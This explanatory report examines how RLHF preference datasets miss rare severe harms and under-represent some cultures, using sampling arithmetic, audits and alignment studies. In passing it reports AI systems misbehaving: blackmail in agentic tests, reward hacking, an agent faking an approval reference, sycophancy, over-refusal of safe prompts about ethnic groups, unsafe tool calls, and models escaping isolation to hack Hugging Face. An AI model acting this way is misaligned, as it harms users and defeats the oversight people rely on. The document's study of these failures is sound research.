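# Gaps in AI preference data: rare catastrophic harms and preferences across cultures

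## What is a preference dataset, and what counts as a gap in one?

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, responses to them, and human choices among the responses. Each choice, called a comparison, records which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. That person is a rater, and all of a dataset's raters make up its rater pool. AI developers use preference datasets to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to give answers that people judge helpful and safe. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset is a well-known public example.

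Preference datasets can miss rare severe harms, which arise in a tiny share of conversations but are grave or irreversible. Such a harm is catastrophic if it affects very many people, as a mass-casualty attack does. Most of the measured evidence concerns harm to individuals, so applying it to catastrophic harms requires extrapolation. Preference datasets can also miss the preferences of people from cultures that supply few of the raters.

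### From a prompt to a trained model

Developers build a language model in two broad stages: pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and post-training, in which developers turn it into an assistant. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in post-training and disclose little about how they do it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic public account of the method. It describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

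Suppose a user writes, "My chest has felt tight since this morning. Should I wait it out?" The prompt enters the dataset, and a language model that has already trained on human-written demonstrations produces several answers. Response A urges the user to call an ambulance. Response B suggests rest and a warm drink. A rater picks A. (InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt.) A separate network, the reward model, trains on many thousands of such choices to predict how much raters would like a response, expressed as a single score. The developers then let the language model answer further prompts, score each answer with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This last step involves no direct human judgement, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it carried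 no human labels. If the comparisons contained nothing relevant to an answer, the reward model's score for it is an extrapolation.

The formula that links choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, underlies the most common type of reward model. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the rewards of the two responses. The chance that a rater prefers A is then

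$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. Training fits the rewards by minimising the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice:

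$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Widening the difference between the two rewards to 3 would raise the predicted chance of A to 95% and cut the loss on a choice of A to 0.05, so training raises the rewards of the responses raters choose relative to those they reject.

Training minimises the average of this loss over the whole dataset. If prompts about chest pain make up 10 of 33,000, they carry about 0.03% of the weight, and a reward model can get all ten wrong and still look accurate. The single score also hides disagreement. If 70% of raters prefer A and 30% prefer B, the best-fitting scores differ by about 0.85 in A's favour, whether the 30% chose carelessly or come from a community with different views. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists the rater's psychology, culture and even the interface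 on the rater's screen among the things a reward model reduces to one number.

### The four things a dataset samples

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that comparisons are judgements people make under instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure, rather than ground truth like the labels in a mathematical dataset. A preference dataset therefore resembles a survey, and it samples prompts, candidate responses, raters and the form of judgement.

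Building a preference dataset starts with collecting prompts. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from customers using an OpenAI testing page. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted these customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Few of the prompts contained a false premise. When the researchers asked the trained model why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. They suspect it did so because its training included too few such prompts. The same failure could be dangerous if the false premise concerned the safe dose of a drug.

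A gap among the candidate responses is harder to see, because the prompts and raters may look fine. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one. If the model that drafts the candidates almost never writes the religious reply, raters cannot choose it, and recruiting more religious raters will not bring their preference into the data.

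InstructGPT's raters were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and because of cost, most comparisons had only one rater each. Ouyang and colleagues note that when text disproportionately affects a minority group, a developer may want to give that group's preferences more weight. The developer can't do this if none of the raters belong to the group.

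People can supervise a model through demonstrations, numerical ratings, written critiques or comparisons, and reward models typically train on comparisons (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026). A comparison doesn't record how good or bad either response is. If both answers about the tight chest had been dangerous, the less dangerous one would still have been recorded as preferred, with nothing to show that neither was acceptable. On some interfaces, raters also report how strongly they prefer one response, but developers commonly reduce this to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, as Lambert notes.

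A quick choice is also weak evidence of what a person will think later. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?* that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. In a separate set of user feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential to do this got thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than the baseline. Thumbs-up ratings are not comparisons, but both record approval at the moment of reading and would miss regret a week later.

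### Coverage is relative to a target

Coverage is how well a dataset represents its target, which is the conversations a deployed model will have and the people it will have them with. A coverage gap is a situation, response type or group that matters in the target but has too few examples in the data for a reward model to learn from. Researchers have not settled how many examples are enough. Lambert lists the minimum number of people needed to represent a population among the field's open questions, and he describes preference data as sparse relative to the complexity of what it has to represent.

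Whether a dataset is large enough depends on its purpose. InstructGPT's reward model trained on 33,000 prompts. Requests for summaries made up 4.2% of the customer prompts, or roughly a thousand examples, which is probably plenty for learning what people like in a summary. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, so a set of 33,000 prompts that mirrored such use would contain at most about 33 cases of that kind. For an event that occurs once in a million conversations, the expected number is 0.03, so the dataset would almost certainly contain none. Yet Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of over 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone, and if each had one conversation a week, the one-in-a-million event would happen about 800 times a week. These estimates are rough and combine figures from different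 companies, but better numbers would hardly change the conclusion.

The number of comparisons in a preference dataset can be misleading. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons from the same prompt were so strongly correlated that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled all the comparisons together as separate items. Thirty-six comparisons on one prompt therefore give much less information than one comparison on each of 36 prompts. Zhang and colleagues' dataset holds 233,319 comparisons from raters in five countries. That is broad coverage for a chatbot that serves only those countries, but if the chatbot is offered worldwide, most countries have no raters in the dataset.

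### The Inglehart-Welzel map

Many researchers describe which people a dataset leaves out by using the Inglehart-Welzel map, a chart of countries on two value scales. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew it from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of what people believe and care about. One scale runs from traditional to secular values and reflects above all how much weight a society gives to religion. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. Together the scales divide the map into four quadrants, such as secular and self-expression. In *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the survey's organisers claim that human belief systems "boil down to" these two dimensions. Zhang and colleagues, who use the scales themselves, concede that they do not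 cover all variation in values. The map's main limitation is that a country's point on it is an average, which is a poor guide to what any one rater from that country will prefer. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about the values they preferred in chatbot replies, a substantial share of people in every country fell in each of the four quadrants.

### A gap in the data is not yet a gap in behaviour

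A model may behave well in situations that its preference data did not cover. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet the model could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although it often replied in English to prompts in other languages. Ouyang and colleagues showed this with hand-picked prompts and did not count successes, so we know that such generalisation happens but not how often. They also measured generalisation across raters by splitting them into five groups, training reward models on four and testing them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the preferences of raters in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out raters with 69.6%. But all these raters had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, so the small drop is weak evidence of how well a reward model would predict the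 preferences of raters from a distant culture.

By contrast, for questions with false premises, both the data and the model's behaviour had a gap. A plausible explanation for the difference is that when the preference data don't cover a case, the model falls back on its pre-training, which may or may not match what people want. Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude why* discusses a more worrying example, agentic misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions while carrying out a task on its own. The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of standard chat-based RLHF data. Anthropic now believes that the behaviour came largely from the pre-trained model and that post-training did too little to discourage it.

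A model can also behave badly when its preference data has no gap. InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because their instructions told raters to reward humility. The data had enough examples, but the raters' judgements favoured the wrong behaviour. Counting what a dataset contains therefore doesn't replace testing what the model does. Industrial RLHF is closed, as Lambert observes, so outsiders can seldom do both for the same commercial model, and the link between data and behaviour remains largely unaudited.

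### Human comparisons beside synthetic data

Human raters are no longer the only source of comparisons. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced, people write a list of principles and a model does much of the judging. The model first criticises and revises its own answers using the principles. Then a model picks the better of two responses to a prompt, guided by one or more principles, and developers train on its choices as they would on human ones. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, Fortune (2026) described it as central to this training method. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) itself says that it plays a crucial role in training, and *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) lists rankings of possible responses among the synthetic data that Claude produces from it. For mathematics and other tasks with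 checkable answers, developers can reward correct results and need no preferences.

Human comparisons remain in use, however. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, write that human feedback still plays a central role in post-training, alongside synthetic data from specifications and constitutions. Lambert writes in a September 2026 version of his book that synthetic comparisons perform about as well as human ones in academic studies, but that the leading laboratories continue to treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. He adds that nobody has studied the best balance between the two across a broad range of tasks. These are the judgements of well-placed people, but so little is published about commercial training that the share of human comparisons is unknown.

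Using a model to judge responses changes the problem of coverage but doesn't remove it. A written principle can describe a harm that no rater has ever seen, so developers don't have to wait for one to turn up in ordinary conversations. But the dataset still needs a source of prompts and candidate responses. In the original form of constitutional AI, as Lambert describes it, the judging model chose between responses from an earlier RLHF dataset, so any gaps in those responses carried over. His rule of thumb is that synthetic comparisons are less noisy than human ones but more biased. A judging model that favours one culture's reading of a principle, for example, will probably favour it in every comparison.

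## Why do rare severe harms seldom appear in preference data?

Most preference datasets are too small to contain more than a few examples of a very rare harm, and training gives those examples no more weight than trivial ones. A bigger dataset would include more examples of some harms, but others would still be missing because models seldom produce them, the people collecting the data exclude them, or they don't fit into a comparison of two chat replies.

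### The sampling arithmetic

Suppose a harm arises in a fraction $p$ of conversations, and a dataset holds $n$ comparisons drawn at random from ordinary use. Each comparison misses the harm with probability $1-p$, and all of them miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that the harm appears at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a harm arises once in a million conversations, a dataset of 150,000 comparisons has a 14% chance of containing a single case. If it arises once in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, even though the expected number of cases is one. One in 10,000 is a realistic frequency for a serious problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

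A reward model is unlikely to learn much from a single example of a harm. If it needed 300 examples and the harm appeared in one of every 10,000 comparisons, the dataset would need about 3 million comparisons. The table gives the same calculation for other frequencies.

| Frequency of the harm | Chance of at least one case in 150,000 comparisons | Expected cases in 150,000 comparisons | Comparisons needed to expect 300 cases |
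|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | 150 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | almost 100% | 15 | 3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 78% | 1.5 | 30 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 14% | 0.15 | 300 million |

These figures are optimistic because the formula treats every comparison as an independent draw, while comparisons on the same prompt all concern the same situation. If the 150,000 comparisons came from 15,000 prompts with ten comparisons each, the chance that the data includes a one-in-a-million situation would fall from 14% to 1.5%.

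The frequency $p$ also depends on which conversations the dataset samples. In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. A dataset with a larger share of coding prompts would contain fewer of these harms than the overall rate implies.

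A sample with no cases at all is weak evidence that a harm doesn't occur. To see how weak, find the frequency at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a harm never appears in $n$ independent trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on its frequency is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 150,000 comparisons without a case, the bound is one in 50,000. A chatbot with 800 million conversations a week could therefore produce the harm up to 16,000 times a week without contradicting the data. A developer would need about 3 million comparisons without a case to lower the bound to one in a million.

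All of this applies to random samples. Developers can also search for rare harms deliberately, which takes far fewer comparisons, but they have to know or guess what to look for.

### Equal weight for unequal harms

Suppose harm A occurs once in 100 conversations and does 1 unit of damage each time, while harm B occurs once in a million and does one million units. The expected damage per conversation is 0.01 units from A and 1 unit from B, which is 100 times as much. But a random sample of a million conversations would contain about 10,000 cases of A and one of B, and the standard training loss averages over examples without regard to how much damage each one does.

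The loss can't account for how severe a harm is, because comparisons don't record severity. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates the problem with a choice between two models. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B makes two small improvements, one in style and one in spelling, each worth 0.2 units. B wins two of the three comparisons, although A is far more valuable overall.

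They then prove that no algorithm that uses only such comparisons can always select the model a developer would most prefer. In rough outline, suppose two developers would choose the same response on every prompt, but one cares mostly about medical safety and the other mostly about polish. Their comparisons are identical, so any such algorithm gives both the same model. If the only models available are A and B, that choice must be wrong for one developer.

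The Bradley-Terry model can in principle recover some strength of preference from the share of raters who choose each response, but Whitfill and Slocum give two reasons why this doesn't solve the problem. First, nearly everyone prefers text without an obvious spelling error, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the two improvements look equally important. Second, most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, which is too few to estimate the share of raters who prefer each one.

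The theorem shows that a wrong choice is always possible, but not how often one occurs in real training. Whitfill and Slocum also tracked 100 held-out examples during a run of direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training evidently trades worse performance on some prompts for better performance on others. The result doesn't show whether the prompts that got worse were the important ones.

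The next stage of training makes the problem worse. Suppose the reward model scores a dangerous answer 3 points below a safe one, and the language model gives the dangerous answer once in a million conversations. Eliminating that answer would raise the average reward by 0.000003. A slight improvement in tone that added 0.01 points to every conversation would raise the average more than 3,000 times as much.

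Weighting each comparison by the severity of the harm can help only if the dataset contains cases of the rare harm. Even then, in the example of harms A and B, one comparison about B would count as much as a million comparisons about A, so one rater's mistake could distort the whole reward model.

### Models seldom write the worst responses

A prompt about a severe danger produces a useful comparison only if at least one of the candidate responses is severely harmful, so that the rater can reject it. If both responses to a request for a poison are refusals, the rater will pick the clearer or more polite one, and the comparison will train the reward model on clarity or politeness instead of harm.

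How often this happens depends on the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to a given query shows a given behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated such probabilities for queries about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, as part of a method for forecasting from small samples. Many queries had elicitation probabilities below 1% but above zero, so even a query that a model refused almost every time could produce useful instructions after enough attempts. Most of these experiments used proxies, such as the probability of a key word in the answer, so the figures only approximate the real danger.

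If a query has an elicitation probability of 1%, meaning each sampled response has a 1% chance of being harmful, then a pair of responses has about a 2% chance of including a harmful one, and a set of nine has about an 8.6% chance. If such queries make up one prompt in 10,000, only about one two-response comparison in 500,000 will contain a harmful response, because both the prompt and the harmful response are rare.

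A behaviour this rare during data collection can still matter in use. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The gap between preference datasets and deployment is nearly as large. People may also use a jailbreak, a prompt or technique that gets round a model's safety training, which makes harmful answers much more likely than they were when raters compared responses. As the model that writes the candidate responses becomes safer, it also supplies fewer harmful examples for training the next reward model.

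### Dangerous and illegal material

Organisers have good reasons to leave the worst material out of a preference dataset. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, whatever the purpose. Detailed instructions for a chemical weapon would be dangerous to store and more dangerous to publish. Raters would also have to read the material, and some of it could distress them.

If a filter removes every instance of a harm, collecting more comparisons will not add examples of it, as it might if the harm were merely rare. The organisers can still include a dangerous request with two safe replies, but the reward model is never trained on a comparison in which the harmful reply loses.

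The evidence for this cause is mostly indirect, because material that organisers remove leaves no trace in the finished dataset. Some of it comes from research on conversations and safety tests. Sharma and colleagues screened out conversations in which users showed malicious intent before they measured disempowerment, reasoning that a model should not empower a user's harmful aims. That was reasonable for their question, but we can learn little from their severe-harm rates about users who are trying to hurt others. When Jones and colleagues needed queries about dangerous substances, they generated them with a "helpful-only" version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a variant built not to refuse. These studies show that researchers filter out malicious conversations and create dangerous prompts artificially, but neither involves a preference dataset, so we can't tell from them how much severe material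 the organisers of such datasets leave out.

### Chat comparisons and the actions of agents

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system, often over many steps. It may do harm through one action among hundreds, rather than in a reply that a rater could compare with another, and each action may look harmless on its own. For example, an agent can bypass a safeguard by entering a made-up reference in an approval field, without writing an objectionable sentence.

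A severe harm is also more likely over a long task than in any single action. If each action has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of causing a severe harm, a task with 200 actions has about a 2% chance of causing at least one. A developer who checked only single actions could easily conclude that the risk was negligible.

Claude 4's chat-based alignment data contained no tool use. In Anthropic's view, such data had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for models that used tools. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) argues more generally that alignment methods built mostly for static text break down when a model makes a sequence of decisions, where one misstep, such as entering credentials, can be irreversible. It proposes training on comparisons between whole sequences of actions. In tests on three fairly small models, the method cut harmful behaviour by up to 50%, which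 suggests that the format of the data matters. But the method also uses explicit safety decisions, and this result doesn't separate their effect from that of the comparisons.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolation from the internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes agents coordinating the hack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. A comparison between two chat replies could not have contained several days of coordinated hacking, but this is not evidence that a gap in preference data caused the incident.

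### Are reward models overconfident on rare cases?

Reward models usually give a score without a margin of error, so developers can't use one to identify uncertain cases and send them to a person. Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, proposes that the scores for rare cases are both inaccurate and overconfident.

Liu hypothesises that reward models develop separate circuits for common and rare situations. A circuit is a group of units in a neural network that work together on a particular job. In this account, the circuits for rare situations get little training, so their predictions are inconsistent and too confident. A language model under training can then drift towards those situations and collect high scores for bad answers, a failure known as reward hacking. Liu proposes finding the weak circuits, generating extra examples that activate them, and penalising erratic responses.

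The paper also states an upper bound on how much worse a reward model can do on rare cases than on common ones. One term in the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of rare training examples, so going from one example to 100 would reduce that term tenfold. But the paper doesn't prove the bound, and an upper bound doesn't show that the gap is large.

Liu reports no experiments, and the studies behind the hypothesis examined how language models process rare words, not how reward models judge rare harms. More relevant evidence comes from Anthropic, whose researchers tried using the company's own reward model to select good training examples of Claude facing ethical dilemmas as an agent. Training on those examples worked worse than training on examples selected by a prompted language model. The researchers believe the reward model was poorly calibrated about appropriate behaviour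 in this setting. The result is consistent with the idea that reward models are unreliable in unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't test whether separate circuits are responsible.

### Does training on common harms carry over to rare ones?

The strongest objection to worrying about these gaps is that a model may not need examples of every harm. A person who has learned not to help with burglary or poisoning doesn't need a separate lesson about nerve gas. If safety training teaches a general concept of harm, a few thousand comparisons about common dangers could also protect against rare ones.

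Some evidence from inside models supports this. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each parameter contributed to harmful answers from jailbroken models, then set to zero the parameters that mattered for those answers but little for ordinary tasks. Zeroing as few as 0.0005% to 0.001% of parameters sharply reduced harmful answers. Zeroing parameters identified from malware requests alone also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had excluded prompts that belonged to both the training and test categories. In one family of models with public checkpoints, harmful generation became easier to separate from useful abilities as alignment training went on, especially after preference optimisation.

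This supports generalisation, since it suggests that different harms share mechanisms that training can affect. But Orgad and colleagues deleted parameters rather than training a model on common harms and testing it on rare ones, and their five test categories were all familiar, such as malware and privacy violations. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) also found that signals specific to one category of harm influence whether a model recognises a request as harmful and refuses it, so a shared signal does not fully explain safe behaviour. A rare category could depend on a specific signal that training never strengthened.

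More direct evidence from Anthropic is mixed. The company trained Claude on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to misbehave, then tested it in very similar scenarios where misconduct, such as blackmail, would help it reach a goal. The training reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

They then tried conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. In the test, by contrast, the model itself had to act using tools. Three million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of a word) brought misconduct down to about 1%, the same result as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios with improved responses. The quality of the responses was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit its constitution, the misconduct rate was 19%.

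So good training data can generalise to situations very different from those it covers. But the successful responses in these experiments explained why one action was better than another, whereas a preference comparison records a choice without a reason. The experiments also used written demonstrations rather than human comparisons. They are evidence that safety training can work in situations it never covered, but much weaker evidence that training on ordinary comparisons will.

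Refusing a harmful request in chat does not ensure that a model will refuse it when it has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave matched harmful requests to five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each request came once as a plain chat and again with tools available, for example to place a trade or retrieve a patient's record. Under standard prompting, between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. The lowest figure is less reassuring than it looks, because that model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

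Gupta and colleagues also found that the internal signal that accompanies refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. In all five, a weaker signal predicted unsafe tool calls. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented only some of these calls, mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all. Instructions that stressed safety helped, reducing one model's failure rate from 25% to 3%, but another's remained at 39%. The prompts with tools named the tools and so were worded differently from the chat prompts, which may explain part of the difference in results. None of the five was a leading commercial model.

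Training models to refuse in text does sometimes reduce harmful tool use, however. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models this way, without any examples of tool use, and then tested them on 296 harmful behaviours not included in the training. Harmful tool use fell by 19.6 percentage points in one model, 54.8 in another and 61.5 in a third. But the method did not work consistently across models, and a developer could not have known in advance which ones would benefit. The experiment also used only one training run per model.

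The most direct evidence on reward models comes from Sharma and colleagues, who tested whether a standard reward model, trained on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, would steer a language model away from disempowering answers. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, they sampled 32 responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had the reward model choose from larger and larger sets of them. The share of disempowering answers hardly changed as the sets grew, though it should have fallen if general training in harmlessness had covered this harm. The prompts were artificial. The harm is also unusual because users often like the answers that cause it, so the failure may come from what people prefer as much as from a shortage of examples.

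These results make it reasonable to expect some generalisation, especially when the rare harm resembles a familiar one and arises in ordinary chat. They don't justify relying on it when the harm takes a new form or when a harmful answer is pleasant to read. Even successful generalisation leaves some failures. Suppose a dangerous request occurs once in a million conversations and safety training cuts the model's failure rate on it to 1%. At 800 million conversations a week, the model would still fail about eight times a week. That is a great improvement on having no protection if each failure harms one person, but it is not nearly enough if a single failure could help someone kill thousands. This conclusion is an inference, since none of these experiments measured a catastrophic outcome.

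## When a severe harm does appear, do raters label it correctly?

Raters often label severe harms incorrectly. Both responses may be bad, so the "preferred" one is only less bad. The rater may like the harmful response, or the harm may be one that only a specialist would notice. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind solves none of these problems, and if most raters make the same mistake, the reward model will assign a higher probability to the wrong answer.

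### Raters without a definition of harm

The most detailed evidence concerns Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Its raters, mostly crowdworkers in the United States, chatted with a model and chose between two possible replies at each turn. For the helpful part of the dataset, they picked the more helpful reply. For the harmless part, they red-teamed the model, deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully in order to find its failures. Here they picked the more harmful reply and the conversation continued from it, while the other reply became the "preferred" one in the data.

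Bai and colleagues let raters use their own intuitions about what counts as harmful. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. But when they looked for their most prolific workers, they found that about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. They judged these workers mainly on how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, not on how well they recognised harm.

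By the time Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, developers had used it to train more than 200 models. They used an algorithm to group the red-teaming prompts by similarity, which produced ten groups: racist language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, offensive language, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs and irrelevant prompts. In one irrelevant prompt, a rater asked whether time flows only forward. Another rater asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup, while others asked about violent crimes.

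None of the ten clusters is about weapons that could kill large numbers of people. A broader cluster could include a few such prompts, but the list looks like what one would expect from people who had to think of harms themselves and mostly chose familiar ones.

The dataset also has no labels for how severe a harm is, so a comparison about alphabet soup counts as much as one about a violent crime. Raters could indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, but Bai and colleagues used this only to discard the weakest preferences. Weighting comparisons by preference strength would not have solved the problem, because a rater can strongly prefer one of two replies to a silly question.

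### A forced choice between two bad responses

Chehbouni and colleagues read a random sample of 4,200 of the 42,000 "harmless" replies. They accepted each rater's idea of what was harmful and checked how the model had responded to it.

| What the preferred reply did | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: declined for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: produced nonsense, repeated the question or failed to understand it | 44.5% |
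| Harmful: answered the harmful request or expressed a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

Raters can produce figures like these without making mistakes. Suppose two-thirds of a model's replies to red-teaming prompts are harmful, and a rater always spots them. If the two replies in a pair are independent, both will be harmful in 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%, of pairs, and the rater still has to choose one as the preferred reply. Real replies to the same prompt are not independent, so the close match with 43.7% is partly luck.

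The unhelpful replies have a similar explanation. If one reply is a racist insult and the other is a string of punctuation marks, a sensible rater will call the insult more harmful. The design of the task probably also made bad pairs more common, because each conversation continued from the more harmful reply.

Comparisons between two harmful replies still teach a reward model which one is worse. If the dataset also contained many comparisons in which a proper refusal beat a mildly harmful reply, the model could learn to rank the refusal above both harmful replies. But only 11.8% of the preferred replies are acceptable, so such comparisons are rare. The damage is more direct when developers also train a language model to imitate the preferred replies, a common step before direct preference optimisation, because over 40% of the examples it learns from would be harmful.

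The audit also has weaknesses. The auditors read the conversations themselves, with only one person reading each. When they checked 400 conversations a second time, Cohen's kappa was 0.50, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Given the sizes of the categories, the two readings matched about 70% of the time. In one case, the readers disagreed about whether a reply criticising the Black Lives Matter movement as too confrontational was harmful or acceptable. But the size of each category hardly changed between readings, so the overall split is more reliable than any single label.

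The problem also appears in BeaverTails, another safety dataset. Its raters marked each answer safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm before ranking pairs. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, 45% of its preferred answers were harmful. BeaverTails drew on Anthropic's red-teaming data, so this is not independent confirmation. But the separate safety labels let developers find the pairs in which neither answer was acceptable.

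### What models learned from the labels

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on the dataset. They chose old models without extensive safety training so that any change in safety behaviour would come from the dataset. Versions trained only on the helpful part refused at most 1.4% of unsafe prompts. Versions trained on the full dataset refused between 44% and 63%, so training on the flawed labels did make the models somewhat more cautious.

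The models also refused between 16% and 34% of safe prompts, up from almost none. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs, often in apologies for not understanding the question. The model probably produced these apologies because the data recorded so many confused replies as preferred.

These refusals were more common for prompts about some groups than others. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-teaming prompts, while "young" and "American" appeared more often in the helpful ones. To test the effect, Chehbouni and colleagues took 50 prompts about discrimination and substituted 50 identity terms into each, making 2,500 prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". The model probably learned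 to treat the name of a group as a sign of harm, because so many of the prompts that named one were racist.

When the researchers removed every example whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms, refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23% in GPT-2 and from 26% to 21% in OPT, but rose slightly in Pythia. Refusals of unsafe prompts also fell in all three models, so part of the improvement may come from having less safety data.

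These models were small and old even in 2024. The researchers also detected refusals by searching short outputs for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which can count confused answers as refusals. The experiment shows what a model with little other safety training can learn from the dataset, but it doesn't measure how often today's chatbots refuse harmless questions about ethnic groups.

Half of the 100 prominent papers that Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed describe a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Some trade-off is unavoidable, since a model that refuses to explain how to kill someone is less helpful to the person asking. But refusing a harmless question because it mentions Hispanic people makes nobody safer, and better data could reduce such refusals without any loss of safety.

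### Harms that people approve of

The raters in Anthropic's dataset were at least looking for harm. People who rate an ordinary conversation usually are not, and they may like a response that harms them. The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues provides the largest body of evidence on this. It covers three ways in which a conversation could disempower a user:

- Reality distortion: the user may come to hold false beliefs, for example because the model confirms that government agents are following them.
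- Value judgement distortion: the user hands moral judgements to the model, for example by asking whether their partner is abusive and accepting its verdict without question.
- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending a partner messages that the model wrote word for word.

The study measures the potential for each kind of distortion, because researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values or does afterwards. Claude models classified the 1.5 million conversations, all from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

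Reality distortion arose mainly from sycophancy, in which a model flatters or agrees with the user instead of being accurate. Users typically brought a belief to the model, asked for confirmation and built on the answer. The model seldom invented the falsehood itself. Users who get the answer they hoped for have little reason to rate it badly.

That fits the thumbs-up ratings described earlier, from a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had approval rates above the baseline, and this pattern was consistent across topics.

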